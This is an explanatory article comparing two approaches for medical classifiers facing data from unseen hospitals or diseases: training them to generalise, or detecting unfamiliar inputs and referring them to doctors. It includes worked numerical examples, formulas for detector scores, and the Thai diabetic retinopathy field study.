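# Generalise or reject: how AI models should handle data from unseen domains

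## Two ways to handle data unlike the training data

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to new inputs. Its accuracy depends largely on how closely the new inputs resemble the examples. In medicine the two often differ, because hospitals use different scanners and stains, treat different populations, and sometimes admit patients with a disease missing from the training data. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Developers can try to build a model that stays accurate after the shift, or add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and withholds the model's predictions on them, so that those cases go to a doctor. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) call these the two prevalent strategies in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

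A common test case, Camelyon17-WILDS, comes from breast cancer pathology. It is one of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled in *WILDS*. It holds small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and a classifier has to predict whether a patch contains tumour. The classifier trains on patches from some of the hospitals and is tested on patches from a different one. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets because accuracy drops substantially under the shift, but they also list others on which a shift did little harm. Where accuracy does drop, developers can try to make the classifier predict accurately on the new hospital's slides, or they can add a safeguard that stops it from predicting there.

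### Domains and kinds of shift

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. Koh and colleagues write this distribution as P_d, where d can stand for a hospital, a wildlife camera or a family of molecules with similar structure. A domain is unseen if the training set contains no data from it. This definition doesn't limit how different an unseen domain may be, but in practice the test domains resemble the training domains, since no model could cope with arbitrary shifts.

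Let x be an input, such as a scan, and y its correct label, such as a diagnosis. Their joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) describes how likely each scan is to occur and p(y|x) gives the probability of each diagnosis for a given scan. Data are in-distribution (ID) when both factors match those of the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when either differs.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged. The inputs look different, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, includes an example from brain MRI, in which a classifier separates people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. The benchmark keeps every scan from one type of Siemens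 scanner out of the training data and uses those scans as the shifted set. Changing the scanner alters the image but doesn't affect who has Alzheimer's.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the training classes. For the same classifier, Gutbrod and colleagues used scans with stroke lesions and scans with gliomas, which are brain tumours. The classifier has no label for either condition. The factor p(y|x) now puts its weight on a label outside the model's list, so any prediction the model makes will be wrong.

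Definitions of semantic shift vary somewhat. Tamang and colleagues count any change in p(y|x), which would include a difference between two hospitals' criteria for the same diagnosis. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that organised much of the field's vocabulary, defines it through a change in the distribution of labels, p(y), and is mainly concerned with new classes. Most research on detection follows this narrower usage.

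Real data can also fall between the two kinds of shift. The collection behind the Alzheimer's benchmark includes CT scans of the same people. Their diagnoses stay the same, so on a strict reading the move from MRI to CT is a covariate shift. But CT shows brain atrophy less clearly and calcification more clearly, and both matter for the diagnosis. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore placed the CT scans with the unfamiliar data that a detector should catch, because one could reasonably expect unreliable predictions. An unchanged p(y|x) guarantees that the right label is among the model's options, but not that the model can find it from an unfamiliar kind of image.

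### Generalisation, adaptation and detection

Methods for handling shifted data differ in their assumptions and aims. Domain generalisation trains a model on one or more domains so that it stays accurate on a domain from which it has no data. Domain adaptation has the same aim but uses data from the target domain. In the comparison by Tamang and colleagues, adaptation uses unlabelled target data, while transfer learning uses labelled target data. Usage is loose here too, and Yang and colleagues describe adaptation as needing a few training samples from the target. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small labelled sample to estimate a correction to an existing predictor, without access to the original training data. A hospital that can collect and label some of its own scans before it starts using a model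 may take this route, though it is then no longer an unseen domain.

OOD detection tries to identify inputs on which a classifier with known classes should make no prediction, without harming its accuracy on the rest. Anomaly detection is a simpler task that treats all normal data as one group and flags whatever deviates from it, in either the appearance or the content of the image. For example, a system that learns from brain scans of healthy adults and flags everything else is an anomaly detector; it gives no diagnosis for the scans it lets through. Selective prediction rejects some of a model's predictions so that few of the accepted ones are wrong. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), work on selective prediction usually concerns errors within the training distribution, whereas OOD detection concerns inputs from outside it.

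Generalisation and detection hardly compete, because they are usually applied to different problems. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, assign covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same, to domain adaptation and generalisation, and new classes mainly to detection. A model would then classify scans of a familiar disease even from an unfamiliar scanner, and reject scans of an unfamiliar disease from any scanner.

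Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also reject covariate shift. Yang and colleagues also define OOD detection as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They think only new classes qualify in most image classification, but they make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where the designers may want predictions only on data exactly like the training data. They call detecting covariate shift controversial because it conflicts with the aims of generalisation. A later version of OpenOOD, a benchmark for detectors on everyday images, merges covariate-shifted images with the ID data, so a detector scores lower for rejecting them. Gutbrod and colleagues object to applying this practice to medicine. Medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, which makes robust generalisation hard. In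 such cases, they think detecting the shift may be more useful than trying to generalise across it.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector gives each input x a score o(x), which should be higher the less familiar x is, and rejects x when the score reaches a threshold τ, that is, when o(x) ≥ τ. The score may come from the classifier's confidence, from the distance between x and the training examples, or from a separate model of the training data.

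*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Netherlands Heart Registration to examine models that predict death after transcatheter aortic valve implantation, the replacement of a heart valve through a catheter. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, on data from the development hospital alone. It reconstructs familiar records well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the unfamiliarity score. A threshold on this score then divides another hospital's patients into those who resemble the development data and those who do not. In several settings, a model performed poorly at a new hospital overall but about as well as at the development hospital for some groups of patients. In others, overall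 performance was acceptable but results were poor for particular groups. Where performance falls quickly as patients become less similar to the development data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that safe use requires flagging the dissimilar patients, and they call better generalisation a complementary solution.

Two quantities describe what a detector does at a given threshold:

- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the model's prediction.
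- Error among accepted cases is the number of wrong accepted predictions divided by the number of accepted predictions.

The error and the rejection rate should be considered together, because a detector can usually lower its error by rejecting more data. A detector that rejects nearly everything may have a very low error but no practical value.

Two further measures use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to describe how well the score separates two groups. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The positive cases are the OOD inputs when the score is used to detect OOD data, and the wrong predictions when it is used to find the model's mistakes. The same score can have very different AUROCs for these two tasks, because the model may be right about an unfamiliar input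 or wrong about a familiar one.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use a single threshold. Researchers therefore also report FPR@95, the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. This metric counts ID inputs as positive, so it measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, and lower is better.

A classifier can still rank patients well at a new hospital when its old threshold no longer suits their scores. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports an example with disease classifiers. Their AUROC measures how well they rank patients with a finding above patients without it. The models were trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and then classified images from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. One model's average AUROC over eight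 shared findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. At the old threshold, its sensitivity for edema, the share of patients with edema whom it flags, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, even though its AUROC for edema at the new hospital was still above 0.82. The model still ranked most patients with edema above patients without it, but nearly all the patients with edema now scored below the threshold. Some sensitivities rose instead. A second model's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, went from 0.495 to 0.700. A detector's threshold is also set on earlier data, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show how many cases the detector will reject in a new place.

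### A worked example

Suppose a new hospital sends 1,000 scans to a classifier. Of these, 900 show diseases that were in its training data, and it classifies 85% of them correctly. The other 100 show a disease that wasn't in the training data, so it gets all of them wrong.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on every scan | 765 | 235 | 0 | 100% | 23.5% |
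| Perfect detector of the new disease | 765 | 135 | 100 | 90% | 15.0% |
| Perfect detector of the new hospital | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | undefined |
| Perfect detector of wrong predictions | 765 | 0 | 235 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy on known diseases raised to 95% | 855 | 145 | 0 | 100% | 14.5% |
| Accuracy raised to 95% and perfect detector of the new disease | 855 | 45 | 100 | 90% | 5.0% |

The detector of the new disease and the detector of the new hospital could each score an AUROC of 1 on its own task. The first rejects 100 scans, while the second rejects all 1,000, including 765 that the classifier would have got right. Calling a detector excellent therefore means little without specifying what it detects.

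Better generalisation corrects the predictions for 10% of the 900 known-disease scans, which removes 90 errors. Of the 145 errors that remain, 45 are on known diseases and 100 are on the new disease. Further improvement on known diseases cannot fix those 100, because the correct label is not among the classifier's options. Used alone, the detector of the new disease removes these 100 errors but leaves all 135 on known diseases. It adds no correct predictions, because the scans it flags go to a doctor.

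Which approach removes more errors depends on the mix of scans. Suppose K scans show known diseases, U show the new one, and training raises accuracy on known diseases by g. Generalisation then removes gK errors, and a perfect detector of the new disease removes U. The two are equal when g = U/K, which here is about 11 percentage points. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans showed the new disease, a gain of about 2 points would be enough for generalisation to match the detector.

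Real detectors reject some scans they should accept and accept some they should reject. Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 40%, and its threshold still accepts 95% of the known-disease scans at the new hospital. It then rejects 45 of those 900 scans and 60 of the 100 scans of the new disease. If the 45 are no harder than the rest, the model would have classified about 38 of them correctly. The system accepts 895 scans and gets about 168 of them wrong, an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 15% for the perfect detector. Whether making about 67 fewer errors than if it accepted every scan justifies 105 rejections depends on how a rejection affects the hospital and its patients.

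## The case for models that generalise to new domains

People who favour generalisation argue that a model should try to label data from a new domain when the correct label is still one of its options, as it is under covariate shift. A lymph node slide from a new hospital may look unlike the training slides, but it still either contains tumour or doesn't. If the model only warns that the slide looks unfamiliar, someone else has to make the diagnosis.

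Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many practical uses call for "graceful generalization" when the covariate shift is mild. Their examples include noisy images, images from different hospitals and a move from handwritten to typed digits. In these cases, they say, we may want the model to handle the new inputs rather than just flag them as different. They regard generalisation and detection as separate goals and want developers to choose between them deliberately.

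They also point to a conflict between building networks to ignore certain changes in the input and detecting those changes. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Let f(x) be the model's output for a scan x, and T(x) the same scan as another scanner would have produced it. If the choice of scanner has no effect on the output, then f(T(x)) = f(x). Any unfamiliarity score that depends only on f is then the same for both scans and cannot distinguish the scanners. Better generalisation therefore makes this kind of detector worse at finding covariate shift. The conflict only affects scores based on the model's own predictions. A separate model of the inputs, such as the autoencoder that Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on heart patients' records, might still detect the change.

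Some methods for improving detection also harm generalisation directly. In outlier exposure, developers train the model to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this training cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10% in a test on small everyday images.

### How developers train for generalisation

A developer who trains for domain generalisation has no data from the new domains, so they cannot calculate the model's expected loss there. Each method therefore minimises a different quantity, and helps only if the training domains are related to the new ones in the way the method assumes.

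The simplest method is to train on data from many sites. Empirical risk minimisation pools N examples from all the hospitals and finds a model h that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(x), y), where ℓ is the loss on one example. If dark staining goes with tumour at one hospital but not at the others, it is a less useful clue in the pooled data. This works to the extent that the training hospitals vary in the same ways that the new hospital differs from them. Five hospitals with the same scanner provide no examples of images from another scanner. Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis*, note that generalising from a single source tends to be harder, because one domain may not capture the variety found elsewhere. But medical data from many sites are expensive to collect and label.

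Augmentation creates some of this variety artificially. The developer alters a training image x to give a new image x′ with label y′, usually the original label, and minimises

λ₁ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + λ₂ E[ℓ(h(x′), y′)],

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the original and altered images. The alteration might rotate the image, add noise or change the colour of the stain. It must leave the label correct, and it should resemble the changes that the model will meet later. Altering the colours on a lymph node slide may be harmless, whereas in a photograph of a mole the colour is part of the evidence for melanoma.

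A different approach is to look for clues that mean the same thing in every domain. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and half of the patients at each have a disease. A shadow on the scan indicates the right diagnosis for 80% of patients at both hospitals. Technicians also put a marker on some scans, and whether a scan has one indicates the right diagnosis for 95% of patients at the first hospital and 85% at the second. Suppose also that each clue is wrong equally often for sick and healthy patients, and that the two clues err independently. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data relies on the marker whenever the clues disagree, because the marker is right for 90% of patients overall. At a third hospital, where the marker is right for only 20% of patients, this model would also be right for only 20%, while the shadow might still be right for 80%.

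Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to exclude such markers in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns a scan into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) says that Φ produces an invariant predictor if a single w achieves the lowest expected loss in every environment, which here means every hospital. The marker fails this test when the model predicts probabilities, because the best classifier gives a marked scan a 95% chance of disease at the first hospital and 85% at the second. The shadow passes because 80% is the best estimate at both.

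Imposing this condition exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes as generally infeasible. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It holds w at 1, as a multiplier on the model's output, and chooses Φ to minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w at w = 1. This gradient measures how quickly a hospital's risk would change if the multiplier changed for that hospital alone. A model that relies on the marker pays a penalty, because the first hospital would do better with more confident predictions and the second with less confident ones. A larger λ gives more weight to agreement between hospitals and less to average accuracy.

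The method depends on differences between the training hospitals. If the marker were 90% reliable at both, nothing in the data would distinguish it from a clue that holds everywhere. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, the main theoretical result for the method covers linear representations and classifiers. It requires sufficiently diverse training environments and certain conditions on how the data arise.

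Domain-adversarial training tries to remove information about the hospital from the features. A feature extractor feeds two classifiers, one predicting the diagnosis and the other the hospital. The hospital classifier learns to minimise its own loss, L_hospital. The extractor and the diagnosis classifier learn to minimise

L_diagnosis − λ L_hospital.

In each training step, the algorithm calculates how changing the features would reduce the hospital classifier's loss. It reverses the sign of this gradient before updating the extractor, so the update makes the hospital harder to identify. The diagnosis classifier's gradient also updates the extractor and trains it to keep what is useful for diagnosis.

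Training a model to produce identically distributed features at every hospital is reasonable if the differences between hospitals are irrelevant to the diagnosis and the disease is about equally common at each of them. It can fail when the disease rates differ. Suppose that 50% of patients have the disease at one hospital and 10% at another, and that training makes the features identically distributed at both. A classifier using those features must then classify the same share p of patients as ill at each hospital. Its error rate is at least |p − 0.5| at the first and |p − 0.1| at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points whatever p is.

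Average loss can also hide poor results for a small group. For example, a model with error rates of 5% on 900 patients from a large hospital and 30% on 100 patients from a small one has an average error of 7.5%. Another model, with error rates of 8% and 12%, has an average error of 8.4%. Ordinary training would select the first model. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, would select the second because it minimises maxᵍ Rᵍ, the largest expected loss over the groups g. At a new hospital with equal numbers of the two kinds of patient, the first model would be wrong 17.5% of the time and the second 10%.

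If the new hospital's patients are a mixture of the training groups, the expected loss there is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This bound doesn't cover a kind of patient missing from every group. The developer also needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and to limit overfitting, because a large network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, leaving the worst-group objective little to correct.

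In broad pretraining, a developer, or more often another organisation, trains a network on a large and varied collection before the medical task, for example by hiding parts of images and minimising the error in reconstructing them. The developer then minimises the diagnostic loss, starting from the resulting parameters. Pretraining helps if the collection includes the kinds of variation found at the new hospital and if the later training preserves the features that handle them. It also makes it harder to establish that a hospital is unseen, since the collection may already contain images from it. Li and colleagues say that pretraining over many classes usually improves detection too, so its benefits aren't limited to generalisation.

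According to Yoon and colleagues, the practical benefit of generalising across sites is that hospitals can adopt a model with little retraining at each one. Researchers have to test the methods at new hospitals to find out whether they deliver this, rather than rely on a lower value of a training objective.

### What happens to a rejected patient

When a model rejects an image in a clinic, someone has to see the patient or look at the image again, and benchmarks don't count that extra work. Google Health ran into this problem when it tested a system for diabetic eye disease in Thailand.

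Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

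In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used a deep learning system at 11 clinics. The researchers made regular visits over eight months, according to Beede's account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). They found a tension between the system's thresholds for image quality and the images that clinics with limited resources could produce.

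MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Blurs and dark areas could hide parts of the eye that the system needed for a definite result.

At first, patients whose images failed the check had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the rejected image showed no disease and the appointment was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Beede writes that the team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and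 decided whether a referral was necessary. She says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety about a possible false positive.

The field study shows the problems a rejection can cause, but it doesn't show that better generalisation would have avoided most of the rejections. The check measured image quality rather than how unfamiliar the images were to the model, and some photographs may have contained too little information for any person or model to interpret. The published figure is also the share of images rejected, which may differ from the share of patients sent elsewhere.

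Still, a national programme could produce many referrals. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million patients a year. If the system rejected a fifth of them, 540,000 would need another assessment, or 2,700 for each retinal specialist, although other ophthalmologists could take some of the work. A model that could read more of the images would reduce the number of referrals. Beede says that an experienced clinician may know how to allow for differences in lighting, and that AI systems also need training to handle them.

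A specialist's reading isn't always better than the model's. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the trial, gives the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 91.4%, against 84.8% for local retina specialists, with nearly the same specificity. These are averages over the trial, and a specialist might do better than the model on the images the model would reject. But where the model would have been right, sending the case to a person may delay the diagnosis without improving it.

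### Unequal rejection across groups

Rejections may also fall mainly on patients who already have less access to specialists. In a study reported by the medical news site MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging. A quality threshold would therefore reject images from primary care nearly three times as often, even though screening there is meant to reach people with no ophthalmologist nearby.

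Accuracy among the accepted cases can also become more unequal. This may happen when a system uses one confidence threshold for everyone, but high confidence is a less reliable sign of a correct prediction in one group than in another. In the following invented example, group A has 800 patients and group B has 200.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 90% | 72% | 86.4% |
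| Patients above the confidence threshold | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Correct predictions among them | 582 | 60 | 642 |
| Accuracy among accepted cases | 97% | 75% | 94.4% |
| Share rejected | 25% | 60% | 32% |

Overall accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, but the gap between the groups grows from 18 points to 22. The system rejects most patients in group B and still makes errors on 25% of those it accepts. If its confident predictions in group B had been slightly worse, accuracy there would have fallen below the original 72% while overall accuracy still rose.

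*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* cites earlier work that found the same pattern in real data. On several datasets, selective classification, another name for selective prediction, magnified disparities between groups. These gaps usually existed before the models rejected any cases. When the researchers used models from distributionally robust training that had similar accuracy across groups, rejecting uncertain cases improved the results for every group. This supports the case for generalisation because it suggests that selective prediction is fairer when a model performs about equally well on all groups.

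*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that a condition called sufficiency can ensure that selective classification improves performance in all groups. Sufficiency means that once the model's representation of a patient is known, the patient's group carries no further information about the correct label. The predictions in the table don't meet this condition, since a confident prediction is 97% likely to be right in group A and 75% likely in group B. Sufficiency closely resembles the condition in invariant risk minimisation, except that the features must have the same relation to the diagnosis across patient groups instead of across hospitals.

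### Replies to the case

Supporters of rejection can answer that if the clinic keeps its earlier procedure, patients the model rejects still get the care that everyone received before the model arrived. The revised Thai protocol came close to this, as specialists reviewed the images without first requiring every patient to travel. Much of the harm in the field study came from automatic referral, which the team could change without retraining the model.

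A poor image can be a reason for referral. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* explains that a dense cataract often blocks the view of the retina, so a grader can't assess retinopathy and should refer the patient to an eye clinic. The patient has a correct retinopathy grade, but the photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine it. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, clinics typically refer patients with ungradable images because half of these patients have significant eye disease. A model that confidently graded all of them could miss that disease.

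This defence works only if a service can see the patients. Needlessly high ungradable rates could strain eye clinics, according to the same study of eye care providers. Its readers disagreed widely about which images were too poor to grade, rejecting between 3% and 27%. Yuan and Lee add that specialist care may be unavailable in low- and middle-income countries even when screening and referral improve. In the Thai trial, retina specialists checked every image for safety, which protects patients but saves the specialists little time. A rejection therefore does much less harm in a city hospital with a specialist on duty than in a rural clinic that sends patients away.

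Generalisation also does not solve semantic shift, since none of the training methods above adds a missing disease to the model's list. Li and colleagues accept this and argue for generalisation only under mild covariate shifts. They object to the usual detectors because they think these are poorly suited to finding new classes.

Differences in medical practice cause a related problem. Yoon and colleagues note that clinics may use different diagnostic criteria and that doctors may interpret the same case differently. If two hospitals would label the same scan differently, a model that predicts the same label at both must be wrong at one of them. Training the model to ignore the hospital would remove the information it needs to choose the right label.

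The restriction to mild shifts is also hard to apply in a hospital that has no labelled scans of its own. A subtle change in image processing may ruin the model's predictions even if a dramatic-looking change of scanner doesn't affect them. The hospital can't measure the error rate directly, so it has to judge from other evidence whether the shift is mild enough to use the model.

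## The case for detecting and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Even without labelled scans, a hospital can measure how much its images differ from a model's training data. People who favour detection want the hospital to use that measurement to send unfamiliar cases to a doctor. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write that a trustworthy model must be able to output "I don't know" and pass control to a human expert.

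### When a prediction can't be trusted

The simplest argument concerns diseases missing from the training data. For an image x, a classifier with K classes computes a number fₖ(x) for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

A classifier's output probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes it knows. A model trained only to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs will therefore divide all the probability between those two, even if the scan shows tuberculosis or someone has uploaded an X-ray of a wrist.

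Diseases that a classifier has no label for can be common as a group even when each is rare. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) mentions a dermatology study in which hundreds of rare conditions made up around 20% of the cases. A classifier without labels for those conditions can correctly diagnose at most about 80% of such patients, however well it generalises.

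Hong and colleagues also warn that models can fail silently on unfamiliar images. A doctor who receives the answer "pneumonia, 97%" can't tell from the answer alone whether the scan resembled the training data. Good average results may also hide the problem. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) found that predictions got worse for out-of-distribution patients both when comparing the quality of intensive care units and when predicting falls. Errors on these patients could distort a unit's rating or the choice of whom to protect from falling.

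Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that some covariate-shifted inputs should be discarded. This challenges supporters of generalisation who accept that models should reject new diseases but want them to cope with every covariate shift. A shift can hide, distort or remove the visual signs that a diagnosis depends on, so that the image no longer shows which of the diseases on the model's list the patient has. The model may still give a confident prediction, and Anthony and colleagues think that training it to generalise to such images would be a mistake.

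Suppose ink completely covers a skin lesion, and 10% of lesions are malignant whether or not they have ink on them. If the rest of the image carries no information about the diagnosis, the best estimate is a 10% chance of cancer for every covered lesion. No training method can improve on this, because the information needed isn't in the image. A new photograph could supply it, and rejecting the image might prompt someone to take one.

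Anthony and colleagues note that a hospital can often identify a new scanner from the records attached to its images, but those records don't cover artefacts such as ink marks, so the system has to find them in the image itself.

It is harder to show that a particular artefact has destroyed the evidence. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, purple ink on images lowered a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but a doctor, or a model trained on images with ink, might still have been able to read many of the same lesions.

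### Adding a detector to an existing model

A detector can often be added without changing the classifier. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods. By their classification, 30 work on a trained model without modifying it, five use a separate model, and five change how the classifier is built or trained.

A hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it can still add a separate detector to reject unfamiliar inputs. A separate detector also simplifies testing. Retraining a classifier to generalise may change its predictions for familiar patients, so the developer has to check those again. Adding a detector leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged on every case the detector accepts. The developer can test the detector on images of the wrong body part, images with artefacts and images of rare diseases, then adjust its threshold without changing the classifier. These tests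 cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the developer thought to include.

Someone also has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Hong and colleagues list seven factors that can shift in medical imaging: the type of imaging, the part of the body, the viewing angle, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the disease or structure of interest, and the patient group. They count a child's chest X-ray as out-of-distribution for a model trained on adults. A system can check some of these factors from a patient's age or the scanner's records, but it has to detect poor image quality or an unknown disease from the image itself.

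### How detectors compute their scores

The detectors below differ mainly in the information they use to compute the unfamiliarity score o(x).

The simplest score comes from the maximum softmax probability:

o(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x).

It costs almost nothing to compute, because the classifier has already calculated the probabilities. The energy score uses the logits directly:

o(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

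The energy score retains information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax removes. Logits of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 11 and 10, about 73% and 27%. Their energy scores are about −1.3 and −11.3, so the first input looks much less familiar. The method relies on the assumption that familiar images tend to produce larger logits.

A model can have low confidence on familiar inputs. Hong and colleagues describe one way to divide predictive uncertainty into three parts. Data uncertainty comes from the cases themselves, for example when two diseases look alike. Model uncertainty comes from how well the model fits its training data, and distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the new input and that data. A confidence-based detector can therefore give a high unfamiliarity score to a scan that is familiar but ambiguous.

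Other detectors use the classifier's internal features. Let z be the list of numbers that a hidden layer of the network produces for x. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from z to the nearest class mean:

o(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where the training images vary a lot.

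A nearest-neighbour detector compares the input with individual training examples. If z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest set of training features, the score is

o(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

This doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its mean, so it may suit a disease with several appearances. But the detector has to store training features and search them. For both kinds of distance, the developer has to choose which layer supplies the features. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one artefact with the Mahalanobis score was the worst for another.

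Some detectors don't need the classifier at all. A reconstruction model, such as the autoencoder used on the heart patients' records, learns to reproduce the training inputs. If r(x) is its reconstruction, the score is

o(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖².

A density model estimates the likelihood q(x) of each input x under the training distribution, and the score is o(x) = −log q(x). This score seems closest to the definition of an unfamiliar input, but it can go wrong when large areas of background dominate the calculation. Anthony and colleagues note that such models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

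The remaining approach trains the classifier with examples of unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)].

The first average covers ordinary training images with correct label y. The second covers outliers and is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability. After training, the developer can use the maximum softmax probability as the score. Alternatively, the developer can add a reject class for the outliers and use its probability as o(x).

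Both methods depend on which outliers the developer uses. For their medical models, Anthony and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles. Learning to tell a photograph of a lorry from one of a skin lesion may not help a model much in recognising a rare skin disease as unfamiliar.

### Two scores for the same scan

An invented example shows how a confidence score and a distance score can disagree. A classifier separates pneumonia from healthy lungs using two features, z₁ and z₂. Their means are (2, 0) for pneumonia and (−2, 0) for healthy lungs. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The logits are 2z₁ for pneumonia and −2z₁ for healthy lungs, so the classifier does not use z₂.

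A new scan has features (3, 6). Its logits are 6 and −6, so the probability of pneumonia is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁻⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.999994.

The confidence score is therefore about 0.000006. If the two classes are equally common, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scans is about 0.15, so the detector easily accepts this scan. The scan would also count as familiar by its energy score, which is about −6, compared with −4 for a scan exactly at the pneumonia mean.

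Because each feature has a variance of 1 and they are independent, the Mahalanobis score is just the squared distance to the nearer mean:

(3 − 2)² + (6 − 0)² = 37.

The matching threshold for this score is about 6, so the distance detector rejects the scan. The scan's second feature is six standard deviations from the typical values for either class, perhaps because the scan shows a disease or an object that was not in the training data. The classifier does not use that feature in its predictions, so its confidence is unaffected.

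The confidence-based detector can also reject a scan that the Mahalanobis detector accepts, because a scan can be hard to diagnose without being especially unusual. A scan with features (0, 0) lies halfway between the two means. The classifier gives each diagnosis a probability of 50%, so the confidence score is 0.5 and the confidence-based detector rejects the scan. The squared distance to either mean is only 4, so the Mahalanobis detector accepts it.

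The distance score depends heavily on how much the training images varied. If the second feature had a variance of 36 instead of 1, the first scan's score would be 1 + 36/36 = 2, and the detector would accept it. Anthony and colleagues suspect this is why feature-based detectors miss some artefacts.

### Skin conditions missing from training

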